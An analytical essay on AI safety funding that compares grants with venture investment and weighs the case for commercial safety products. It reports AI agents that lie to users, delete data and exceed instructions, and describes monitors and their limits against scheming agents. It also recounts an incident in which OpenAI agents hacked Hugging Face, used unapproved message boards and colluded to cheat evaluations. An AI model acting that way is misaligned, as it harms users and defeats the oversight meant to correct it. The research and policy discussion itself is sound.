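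The AI Safety Fund is an older, smaller fund that AI companies and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund's recipients include researchers who test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that lead to large-scale harm. By November 2026 the fund appeared to be winding down.

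In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That comes to $50 million a year, more than the total funding of the Alignment Project. Because Nvidia is donating its own product, the gift may well cost the company less than $250 million. The researchers can use the gift only for computing, though many alignment experiments need a lot of it. Manifund does not include the donation in its table.

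Coefficient Giving's investments could also be counted on both sides of the comparison, because it sometimes buys shares in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 it said that it would by default donate all of these shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, so that it has no financial interest in companies that its policy work might affect. According to the foundation's announcement, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

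If Coefficient Giving invested $10 million in an AI safety startup and listed the purchase among its commitments, the money would be counted twice, once in a venture tracker's commercial total and once in the philanthropic total. Double counting a few million dollars would hardly matter, but double counting hundreds of millions could distort any comparison with specialist companies, whose 2025 total was $626 million.

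### The ratio for 2025

Investors put $18 billion into security and privacy startups of all kinds, according to Crunchbase, about 51 times the $351 million committed by Coefficient Giving, the largest donor. New Market Pitch counts only specialist AI safety companies, and its total of $626 million is about 1.8 times the same $351 million.

Both calculations count only one donor's grants. The table below repeats them with the stricter count and with Manifund's full total, and adds two of the intermediate venture counts. Each cell gives the investor dollars per dollar of grants.

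| Commercial count for 2025 | Against $220 million (stricter count) | Against $351 million (Coefficient Giving) | Against $566 million (all donors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase, all security and privacy startups ($18 billion) | 82 | 51 | 32 |
| Software Strategies Blog, "AI security" startups ($6.34 billion) | 29 | 18 | 11 |
| Momentum Cyber, AI security ($2.3 billion) | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| New Market Pitch, specialist AI safety companies ($626 million) | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

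The ratio depends far more on which companies are counted than on which donors are. Moving from the strictest count of grants to the widest changes it by a factor of 2.6, while moving from all cybersecurity companies to specialists changes it by a factor of 29.

The 51-to-1 figure compares an industry with a research field. The industry includes companies that manage office laptops and sell privacy tools to consumers, while the research field includes mathematicians paid by grants to study alignment. The figure is a fair measure of how much larger cybersecurity is as a business, but it is close to meaningless as a measure of how much more people invest in making AI safe, because most of the companies it counts have some other aim.

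The specialist count allows a closer like-for-like comparison. Without LMArena and Airia, two large recipients that fit the label only loosely, the 2025 figure falls to $426 million. That is 1.2 times Coefficient Giving's grants but three-quarters of what all donors gave, so by this measure philanthropic funding was already larger that year.

### The ratio for 2026

Specialist companies had raised about $777 million by early September 2026, based on New Market Pitch's count plus the three large rounds since May. Donors are putting in more, with $1 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, so the ratio of investment to grants is about 0.8 to 1. In 2024, the ratio was 2.2 to 1 based on the same two sources, with $369 million in venture money and $168 million in grants.

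However, the $777 million covers about eight months, while the $1 billion is a forecast for twelve. At the same pace, specialists would raise a little over $1.1 billion in 2026, roughly level with Coefficient Giving. That pace depends on very few deals, and one more round the size of Goodfire's $150 million would be enough to change which side is ahead.

Manifund's broader total of $1.85 billion clearly exceeds even a full year of specialist funding rounds, but it includes the ambitions and estimates described above. Whether giving keeps growing will depend partly on whether Anthropic and OpenAI go public, because many likely new donors hold stock in them.

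Investors still put far more money into cybersecurity as a whole than philanthropists give to alignment. Crunchbase counted $10.6 billion of cybersecurity investment in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives about $21 billion for the year, compared with $1 billion in grants. That ratio of 21 to 1 is down from 51 to 1 in 2025. By this estimate, security funding rose by less than a fifth, so nearly all of the fall in the ratio comes from the rise in grants.

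### Money for several years, and money for sales

Neither total measures a single year's spending. The Redwood and Epoch grants add $138 million to Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments, but spread evenly they pay for about $58 million of work a year. Manifund's table is inconsistent about this, counting Coefficient Giving's multi-year grants in full but spreading a German investor's €50 million over three to seven years, which gives about $10 million for 2026.

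If recipients spend half of each grant or funding round in the year it arrives and half in the next, spending in 2026 is half of what arrived in 2025 plus half of what arrived in 2026. For Coefficient Giving's grants this is ($351 million + $1 billion) ÷ 2, or about $676 million. For specialist companies it is ($626 million + $777 million) ÷ 2, or about $702 million. This assumption raises the 2026 ratio of company to donor money from 0.8 to 1.04, so donors are no longer ahead.

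Companies lose their lead because donors' commitments nearly tripled in a year, while their own fundraising grew more slowly. When commitments grow quickly, spending lags behind. Even the assumption that commitments are spent over two years probably overstates the research that donors are paying for in 2026, because an organisation that received a large grant in August can't have spent half of it by December. Resolution also has to hire most of its staff before it can spend much.

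The other adjustment is to count only money spent on research and engineering. Some of the $626 million that specialist companies raised in 2025 went to sales and marketing. No tracker reports the share, but if half of the total went to research and engineering, that would be $313 million, slightly less than Coefficient Giving's $351 million. The 2025 ratio would then fall from 1.8 to 0.9.

Not all grant money goes to research either, since Coefficient Giving's total includes training programmes and events. The stricter count of $220 million leaves out most of these, and the companies' $313 million is about 1.4 times as much. The two would be equal if companies spent only about 35% of what they raise on research and engineering.

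## The view that safety for advanced AI can be sold as a product

Investors can fund the same work as grants only if companies can sell the kind of safety that donors pay for. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks they can in a few areas. Apollo tests frontier models for scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing its own goals. Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), published as Apollo announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, argues for turning part of that work into a business.

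Hobbhahn uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, for example by competently running projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. Hobbhahn is less sure that the argument holds for superintelligence. An AGI safety product makes AGI systems meaningfully safer and also turns a profit. Hobbhahn expects to find these products in five areas: model testing software, monitoring and control of AI agents, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), automated attacks that look for a model's weak points, and computer security for companies that build or use AI. Two examples are Goodfire, which works on interpretability, and the AI Underwriting Company, which creates standards and insurance for AI risks.

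The argument holds only if the incentive to reduce extreme risks is close enough to the incentives that paying customers create. If it is not, Hobbhahn says, such companies are "an actively bad idea", because the need for revenue will pull people who could have done useful research into work that matters less.

### From today's systems to later ones

Hobbhahn expects AGI to come from some version of the current recipe: a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots), a large initial training run, and then a huge amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on longer and longer tasks. There may be breakthroughs in memory and in learning on the job, but they would not change the basic approach.

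If that is right, many of today's tools will still work. Software that writes, runs and scores tests barely depends on the design of the model it tests. A monitor that reads an agent's code and commands could remain useful even if people can no longer read the model's reasoning, because the agent still has to interact with other software. Most security controls depend on what a system can access and who is using it.

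Hobbhahn says the case depends on this assumption, so it should not convince anyone who thinks that today's safety research won't help with systems that do research by themselves. That includes people who think the field first needs progress in theory, such as agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Hobbhahn himself thinks that theoretical groups like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should stay nonprofit, along with most work on AI governance, because looking for a business case would distract them from their subject.

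Apollo's later statements somewhat weaken this step. Apollo Research said in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it had moved its main research effort from testing current models to studying whether and how scheming will arise in future ones, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. In September, Hobbhahn warned in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are becoming less effective.

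Neither statement contradicts the January argument, because a company can sell testing software without promising that one model's results will predict the next model's. But a tool has to keep working on a model that hides things better than its predecessor, which is harder than working on a new type of network. The best tool in *AuditBench* lost most of its advantage on some of the models trained not to confess. Hobbhahn's January examples mostly concern changes of architecture, where the case for transfer is strongest.

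The time between today's tools and AGI may also be short. In the September statement, Hobbhahn cited Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If AGI in Hobbhahn's sense is close, the basic recipe has less time to change, which helps the argument, but a startup also has less time to find customers and grow.

### From common failures to rare ones

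Companies will pay to stop their AI systems from leaking private data or being jailbroken, which means being prompted into breaking their rules. A frontier lab should also worry that a model it uses internally is scheming. Hobbhahn concedes that these two sets of problems mostly don't overlap, and claims only that they sometimes do.

In some of those cases, the same method would help with both problems, but nobody has developed it yet. Once someone has a good way of reading a model's internal workings, or a monitor whose scores can be trusted, adapting it to another kind of failure should be fairly easy. In other cases, the ordinary solution also helps with the extreme problem. Access control is the clearest example, because an agent that can't open the payroll database can't leak it, whether a criminal has tricked the agent or the agent has aims of its own.

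Common failures are also much easier to learn from, because they happen every day and customers complain about them. A company can improve its product by fixing these failures and then, if its methods transfer, apply them to failures that almost never happen.

Apollo Research is trying to sell safety as a product with Watcher, a monitor for AI coding agents that it introduced in February 2026. Its *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) lists failures the company sees in real use, in which agents strategically lie to their users, introduce security holes, delete data and go far beyond their instructions. Strategic lying is close to what Apollo studies in frontier models, so here the product overlaps with its safety research. Watcher scores each action as the agent takes it, blocks dangerous ones, such as leaking a password or publishing private code, and lets routine ones through without asking anyone.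 According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, the company tuned it using research on tens of thousands of records of coding agents at work and more than 40 types of failure.

Developers hate interruptions, and Apollo itself says that people get around security that slows them down. This makes monitoring for rare sabotage harder to sell than monitoring for common leaks. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If a million actions include 1,000 leaks, the monitor raises 990 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about half of its alarms are real. If the million actions instead include one act of sabotage by a scheming agent and no other bad actions, about one alarm in a thousand is real. Few paying customers would read a thousand alarms to find it, and a sensible vendor would raise the threshold until the alarms became worth reading.

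The calculation also favors the monitor by assuming that sabotage is as easy to detect as a leak, even though a scheming agent would try to hide its actions and a careless one wouldn't.

Transfer is still possible. A lab could buy the same software, make it far more sensitive, and pay people or use other models to review the extra alarms. But customer complaints will improve the monitor mainly at the settings customers use. A direct test would be to tune a monitor only on everyday failures, then count how many planted acts of sabotage it catches. In January, Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most obvious AGI safety product, but acknowledged that this had not yet been confirmed in practice.

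### How big the market could get

As AI systems outcompete people in more of the economy, the people overseeing those systems will need tools to keep them safe and secure. Hobbhahn notes that IT security is about 5 to 10% of the size of the IT market and thinks AI safety could plausibly become a similar share of the AI market. The share could be much smaller if alignment turns out to be easy, or much larger if safety becomes the only thing holding back very capable systems.

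That would be an enormous change. Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, who make their own case for safety startups in an essay for BlueDot, put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. Five to ten percent of that would be $9.5 billion to $19 billion, or 15 to 30 times the $626 million that specialist AI safety companies raised that year. (Investment and sales are different things, and the IT figure is about sales, so this gives only a sense of scale.)

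A market of that size might still consist mostly of leak filters and fraud detection. Hobbhahn responds that private companies will probably lead in AI safety, because companies and governments are the most influential players in almost every field and nonprofits rarely are. He argues that extreme risks have to be dealt with before they happen, so the leading companies need people who understand and care about them. The third step is therefore more a reason for people worried about these risks to enter the market than a forecast that customers will pay to prevent catastrophes.

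Hobbhahn also argues that outside companies would be useful even if the labs did much more safety work. Labs are racing one another and won't cover everything, and an independent company can add protection at the point where customers use a model. It would also see failures in real use that a research group would struggle to find.

### What extra computing power would buy

Finally, Hobbhahn wants AI systems to do more of the safety work, and expected in January that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for this in 2026 or 2027. *The case for AGI safety products*, a shorter version of the same post, gives examples of what more computing power would allow. An automated testing system could create more scenarios, an automated attacker could search through more strategies, and a monitor could train for longer on more synthetic data. Hobbhahn thought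 people still had to intervene too often for any of this to scale freely, but that this level of spending was within reach.

Investors may be better placed than donors to provide that kind of money. Hobbhahn guesses that venture capital moves faster on average. Mawby and Landes compare the $180 million that Flapping Airplanes, an AI startup, raised in one round with what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year.

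Later events have weakened this part of the argument the most. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed nearly twice the amount of the Flapping Airplanes round. Its grants to Redwood Research and Resolution this year fall within or above Hobbhahn's range, although they cover salaries as well as computing. Donors can also move fast, as Coefficient Giving did when it approved the mathematicians' institute in 12 days.

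Companies still have one advantage in that product sales can keep funding the computing a product needs, while a grant runs out and must be renewed. Hobbhahn never claimed that only investors could fund this work, and wanted donors to treat it as a growing priority.

### What customers can teach a safety company

Mawby and Landes admit that markets are terrible at pricing safety, but they still favour companies because they think the alternatives lack money, feedback and a way to get safety research into use. Both have a stake in the answer, because Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes works at BlueDot, whose courses have led to at least four startups.

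Their main point is that revenue tests whether anyone wants the work. A research group can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers that its work matters, even if nobody uses it. A company learns quickly if nobody is buying its product. *Don't default to nonprofit* (2026), an essay from Manifund, estimates that donor-funded groups go 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds, while a company can hear from its customers within days or even seconds.

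The Manifund essay also describes the limit well. A company gets paid only for goods it can withhold from people who don't pay, which include a bank's leak filter but not a lower chance of an epidemic.

Sales are good evidence about the failures that customers notice. A bank will cancel a monitor that gives its staff too many false alarms, but it can't tell that the monitor would have missed a scheming model. Mawby and Landes count visible failure as a strength of companies, since everyone can learn from a bankruptcy, while a useless research paper goes unnoticed. But a safety product can sell well and still fail unnoticed at the task that matters most for catastrophic risk.

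Mawby and Landes make a stronger argument about distribution. A researcher who publishes a technique has to hope that executives will understand it and care about the risk, whereas a company can turn it into a product, which large organisations are used to budgeting for. They compare AI to card payments. A transaction passes through a payment processor, a card network and two banks, and it would be odd to leave all fraud prevention to the banks. A request to an AI application similarly passes through filters and monitoring software as well as the lab's model, and each is a place to catch a problem. They add that once companies can buy a form of safety, governments can require it. That would work even for protection that no customer wants, as long as somebody has already built it.

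Proponents' historical examples show successful companies using their money and position to give something away. Volvo developed the three-point seatbelt and gave away the patent, which reduced its own market share, and the belt is thought to have saved about a million lives. Cloudflare protects the websites of journalists and activists for free. These examples are a reason to want safety-minded people running rich companies, but they don't show that customers will steer a company toward the most important problems.

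### Alignment that pays for itself

AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, is more optimistic about the labs' incentives. Researchers often call the extra cost of building an aligned AI system, compared with an equally capable unaligned one, the "alignment tax". In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), AE Studio argues that this tax can be negative because some alignment methods also make a system more capable. Competition would then force every lab to use those methods.

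The main example for this view is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. This made chatbots less toxic and much more useful, so the big labs all adopted it. AE Studio quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that alignment training improved the capabilities of large models, while models below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) got worse. A later AE Studio post, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, collects more cases, including a 2025 study by Chowdhury and Caragea in which a model answered maths and commonsense questions more accurately by checking each step of its own reasoning.

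Readers of the first post objected that the gain comes from the helpful part of RLHF. They argued that if the people rating answers were told to ignore harm, the model would probably be at least as capable and would refuse less. Another reader pointed out that alignment research can make AI more useful on average while safe advanced AI remains harder to build than dangerous advanced AI. That difference in difficulty is what matters for catastrophe. AE Studio accepted the distinction but replied that a method powerful enough to make AI more useful and also narrow that gap would still be worth finding.

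RLHF shows that labs adopt alignment methods quickly when customers like the results. But AE Studio itself says RLHF probably won't scale to much more capable systems. And if a method pays for itself, the labs will fund it themselves, which leaves donors to fund the methods that don't.

Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs AI safety hackathons, takes a wider view of what companies could sell. Its essay *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* describes four areas. Deployment safety covers misuse and data leaks, and the essay's examples include Lakera, which Check Point later bought. Interpretability and oversight covers tools for tracing why a model did something. Alignment covers cleaner training data, attack testing and designs that are safe from the start. AI defence covers protecting infrastructure and governments from attackers who use AI.

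The fourth area is very broad. Apart's examples are Darktrace, CrowdStrike and Siemens, which sell ordinary cybersecurity, some of it using AI. The essay compares more than $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety and treats the gap as an opportunity. A reader objected that the $67 billion already includes a lot of spending on reliability, security, monitoring and data protection. Apart agreed "completely" and said its main point was that the AI safety field makes too little use of commercial markets.

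### Companies that drift

The most common worry about safety companies is that they start with good intentions and end up doing something else. Hobbhahn takes this worry seriously and gives examples. A company that sells safety tests to labs might find that the labs will pay more for capability tests, or for practice tasks to train their models on. A company that builds safety monitors might find it more profitable to use them to analyse how capable AI systems are. Or there might be too few labs to support a business, so the company starts selling to ordinary firms without good reason to think the work will transfer.

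Motivated reasoning makes this hard to stop. A company can nearly always argue that the profitable choice will help safety in the long run, by making the company bigger or teaching it to build better tools. Sometimes the argument is true, and Hobbhahn admits to being personally worried about telling when it is.

To give its mission some protection, Apollo Research (2026) has reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board grows that large, for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If every director has one vote, mission directors hold a third of the votes on a board of three or six, so they can object but cannot win a vote without support from other directors. Apollo also keeps its product team separate from its research, some of which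 will still depend on donors.

Apart advises founders to take investment late, so that they keep control, and not to grow fast until the company has both about $1 million in yearly revenue and incentives that fit its purpose. According to the Manifund essay, a public benefit charter gives directors some protection from investors, but there is little legal mechanism to make them put the public benefit first.

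Mawby and Landes have a bolder reply, that drift is often good because the original mission was mistaken. A reader of Hobbhahn's post argued similarly that successful startups usually change direction at least once, and that a company that first builds something popular can return to safety a year later with far more money and staff. Both replies have some force when the mission was wrong in a way that customers could detect, but they don't help when it was right and nobody would pay for it. Returning to safety also requires that the founders still want to and that their investors let them.

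Apollo's record so far gives little support to either side. It said from the start that it would move from frontier companies to a broader market, and anyone can now sign up for Watcher. In the same months, its research moved toward future systems, work that no ordinary customer would have asked for. But Apollo has been a company for less than a year, and the pressure Hobbhahn describes would normally grow with later funding rounds.

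### More reliable AI, more AI in use

A different objection is that safety products could do harm by working well. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), Wei Dai divides problems by whether decision-makers can see them. Company leaders and governments probably won't allow the release of a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but they may go ahead without noticing problems that are obscure or fall in a common blind spot. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like work on making AI more capable.

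Commercial safety products mostly address problems customers can see, since customers don't buy solutions to problems they can't. Apollo's marketing also supports the idea that unreliability slows the deployment of AI agents. When Apollo announced Watcher, it said agents were "too insecure and unreliable to run unsupervised at scale", and that people's limited attention was the bottleneck.

If a monitor stops 90% of the failures it can recognise, and its customers respond by running five times as many agents, half as many recognisable failures get through as before (5 × 0.1 = 0.5). But the failures it can't recognise rise fivefold, so whether the world is safer depends on how bad those are.

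A reader considering building monitors raised this worry with Hobbhahn. Apollo replied that monitors would make ordinary developers somewhat more productive but would hardly affect the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full time on better models. The reader answered that more useful agents also make AI companies more profitable, and so fund the next generation of models. This effect is harder to dismiss, although one startup's contribution to it must be tiny. It would matter more if monitoring became standard, as its sellers hope.

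Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back when they can see a problem. If they release flawed systems anyway, fixing the flaws loses little time and prevents some harm. Dai also describes a counterargument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a hidden problem may require solving a visible one first, so work on aligning current models builds the skills needed for later ones. This is close to Hobbhahn's claim about transfer, and people who accept one will probably accept the other. Dai replies by asking whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

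Some safety companies might make hidden problems visible, which is what Dai most wants. Dai thinks this is almost as good as solving them. A monitor running in thousands of offices could collect real examples of agents deceiving people, which researchers badly need. But those examples often contain the customer's private code. Mawby and Landes, who discuss trade secrets more generally, say the choice is often between hidden research and no research. For Dai's purpose, though, an example that stays inside one company is worth much less than one that regulators can read.

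### If others would build it anyway

One objection is that if safety products make money, people who care only about money should eventually sell them, so people who care about catastrophe could work on something else. Hobbhahn first replies that a market can take years to appear on its own, especially when customers' problems lie partly in the future. Mawby and Landes point out that Stripe, which made online payments easy for developers, was founded in 2010, although online payments had existed since the 1990s. They think getting a safety product onto the market even six months earlier could be important.

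Hobbhahn's second answer is that the people who understand the risks of AGI mostly work in nonprofits or frontier labs, and a company without them would struggle to build good tools. A company selling safety for advanced AI also has to prepare for threats that have not yet appeared, so it needs to work out what could go wrong as well as respond to customers' complaints. Hobbhahn hopes that a few companies like this would set standards for the rest.

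The first answer was more convincing in January than it is now. Investors are already funding security for AI systems, and Onyx, Zenity and HiddenLayer have all raised large rounds since July. That market no longer needs safety researchers to create it, and Hobbhahn's own forecast of a huge market implies that more competitors will come.

The argument about knowledge has held up better but applies to a narrower set of products. A profit-seeking company can learn to stop an agent from deleting a database, because its customers will tell it whenever it fails. It has much less reason to learn how to catch an agent that is waiting for a better moment to misbehave. Hobbhahn's case is strongest for products that catch such agents, but nobody has yet shown broad demand for these products.

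## The view that markets underpay for preventing catastrophe

Demand for products that catch scheming agents may stay weak because the most likely buyers, the frontier labs, would pay for only part of the damage if one of their systems caused a catastrophe. They therefore have less reason to prevent one than the people who would suffer the rest. Markets may also underpay for prevention because knowledge that protects everyone is hard to sell, and because a company that pays for its own safety checks may get lenient ones.

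### A company can't lose more than it is worth

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, makes the first argument with a hypothetical example in which a malicious user carries out a cyberattack with an Anthropic model, causing $5 trillion of damage. Ball values Anthropic at $800 billion. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) calculates that even if every victim sued and won, they could recover at most 16% of their losses ($800 billion ÷ $5 trillion). The other 84% would fall on them or on taxpayers. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such disasters when doing so costs money today.

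Baker makes "little" more precise. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, its expected cost to society is $5 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $500 million. The company's expected cost is the same probability multiplied by the most it can lose. Baker puts that at $400 billion rather than $800 billion, because much of a company's value is goodwill, and a company that owed half its market value would already be bankrupt. The company's expected cost is then $40 million, or 8% of society's.

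Its safety spending would not be as low as 8% of the ideal, because the first precautions do the most good. Baker's figures imply that every $20 million spent cuts the remaining risk to a tenth. A company that cares only about its own losses would spend $13.3 million and stop there, since the next dollar would save it less than a dollar. Society would want it to spend $35.2 million. So the company spends 38% of the ideal amount, but the remaining chance of disaster is about 1 in 46,000 instead of 1 in 576,000. (Baker says society still faces $122 million of risk when the company stops. That seems to include the $13.3 million already spent, and the expected damage alone is about $109 million.)

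In this model the shortfall is $20 million × log₁₀($5 trillion ÷ $400 billion), or about $22 million. It does not depend on the probability of the attack, provided that probability is high enough for the company to spend anything. People who disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is could therefore agree on how much a company underspends. The model's weak point is its assumption that $20 million cuts the risk to a tenth. Nobody knows the real cost, or whether the risk falls smoothly with spending.

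The size of the disaster matters much more. Lawfare published an article that compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and with the Covid pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. For a company worth $800 billion, the share of the loss it could bear is as follows:

| Disaster | Damage | If the company can lose $800 billion | If it can lose $400 billion |
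|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 100% | 100% |
| Ball's cyberattack | $5 trillion | 16% | 8% |
| Covid in the United States | $16 trillion | 5% | 2.5% |

A disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina would far exceed California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophe, but a large lab could pay for all of it. The bankruptcy argument therefore applies only to larger disasters or smaller companies. For example, a startup worth $40 million could cover only 4% of a $1 billion loss.

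In law and economics, a company takes the right amount of care when one more dollar of precaution would prevent exactly one dollar of harm to anyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews what pushes companies away from that point. The best-known cause is being "judgment-proof", which means that a company can't pay for the harm it causes. A company may also expect a government bailout, or neglect safety research because it is racing for market share. A lab that prevents an AI accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 gets only part of the benefit, because such an accident would hurt the whole industry's reputation.

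Trout also finds that markets discipline companies much better for accidents involving their products than for other accidents, and much better for small risks than for large ones. A bank that loses data because of a bad chatbot can switch suppliers, but most victims of an epidemic would have no contract with the company responsible.

Lawsuits cannot compensate for some harms. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), calls these harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, disasters that stop the courts from working, and deaths on a scale that no insurance policy would cover. Even at $1 million per death, a million deaths would come to $1 trillion, more than Ball's example company is worth.

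All of this describes a company that cares only about money, but the people who run labs would also die in a global catastrophe, and Baker credits AI companies with outstanding safety work that nobody forced them to do. Still, a lab that wants to do more safety work than its finances justify has to keep up with rivals that don't, and the researchers and computers it assigns to safety aren't available for its next model.

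### Knowledge that protects everyone

Even if every lab could pay for all the harm it caused, labs would still underinvest in safety research because other labs share the benefits. Suppose a method for detecting hidden aims costs $30 million to develop and would reduce the expected losses of each of five labs by $10 million. The five together would save $50 million, but no single lab will pay $30 million to save $10 million. Economists call such knowledge a public good, because one lab's use of it leaves just as much for the others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it once it is published. Trout lists these spillovers, along with the large upfront cost, among the reasons that labs do too little safety research.

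A startup could develop the method and sell it to all five for $8 million each. It would have to keep the method secret, or at least keep the software to itself. That can work for a finished monitor, but it works badly for a proof, or for the discovery that a popular safety test doesn't detect what it is supposed to, because a buyer who has heard the result no longer needs to pay for it. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes in the method.

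Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Semafor that philanthropy has "a huge space" to fund public goods of this kind before governments are ready to regulate. Regulators could later hire the people trained through these grants. Berger said government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Still, governments already do some of this work. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has carried out 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to the newsletter X-Risk Daily.

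Buyers also tend to pay for protection against things they have seen happen. A company that has lost a database through an agent's mistake knows roughly what a better monitor is worth, but no buyer can learn the value of preventing extinction that way. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, said in a talk published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that after the shocks economists usually study, output recovers and people rebuild, whereas an extinction leaves nobody to learn from it. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of such a catastrophe over the coming century.

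Insurers price events that have never happened when they are required to. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The insurer gets a detailed scenario, such as a bomb that scatters radioactive material over part of a city, and estimates the claims it would face. For AI, this would give labs and insurers a specific estimate to debate. But insurers would still be estimating the cost of a disaster, which is easier than estimating how likely it is or how much a particular safety measure reduces that likelihood.

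### Who investigated the Hugging Face hack, and who paid

The third argument is about trust in AI companies. Berger told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". A recent case shows how an outside check works when no law requires one. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

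OpenAI then asked METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI let them talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' private reasoning. Their report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is 91 pages long.

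The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. Redwood is funded by grants, mainly from Coefficient Giving, so donors in effect enabled Greenblatt to turn down a fee. Berger, whose organisation funds Redwood and so has an interest in the matter, said infrastructure like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropic support.

SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI contributed for its own models, or roughly $300 per transcript. They needed AI agents to get through so much material, but found that the agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported their warning that using the credits could weaken the investigation. They depended on OpenAI both for the models they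 used to examine its models' behaviour and for the credits to run them.

The limits OpenAI set probably mattered more than the credits. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agreement covered only what the agents did, thought and said to each other from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI defined. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for fixing it. OpenAI reported that agents had used unapproved message boards during training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

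Greenblatt nonetheless called the arrangement an excellent precedent, and few companies have ever given outsiders this much access after an accident. But the case only partly fits the independence argument. The willing client could presumably have paid a fee, so a market for this kind of investigation could exist. Grants removed the suspicion that a fee would have created, but even larger grants would not have given the investigators power over which questions they could ask. That would have required a law or a tougher agreement.

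Better technology can help with access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of one of Google's smaller Gemini models by AVERI, an institute that works on verifying AI. After both sides approved the code, AVERI's encrypted questions and the encrypted model went into a secure part of Google's computers. AVERI alone graded the answers. Google got a confidential report but the public got no safety score, so outsiders learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

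Donor money can also create conflicts of interest. Semafor's interviewer told Berger that some people see Coefficient Giving as the "Anthropic Foundation" because Anthropic's executives favour it. Berger rejected the description. Most of the money Coefficient Giving has given so far came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But if Anthropic shareholders become large donors, a grant-funded investigation of OpenAI would rely partly on money from the owners of its main rival.

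### Laws that make the labs buy

Supporters of commercial safety have a good answer to much of this. Labs will buy outside checks, even if they don't want them, if a law requires it. The leading proposal is for governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI companies against safety goals. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reviews the proposal's progress. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers. A California bill that offered certified companies a shield from lawsuits failed this year.

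The standard a verifier applies matters as much as whether a lab has to hire one. Illinois's new law, SB 315, requires auditors to assess whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is easier if the framework is weak. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a draft of the federal bill would also have required auditors to judge whether the company's measures were adequate against catastrophic risks. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains that CAISI and other government bodies, rather than the company, would set the acceptable level of risk. The same article predicts that voluntary schemes will cover everyday but serious risks, such as unreliable business agents or chatbots that encourage self-harm. This fits the view that customers won't pay for protection against other risks unless a law requires them to.

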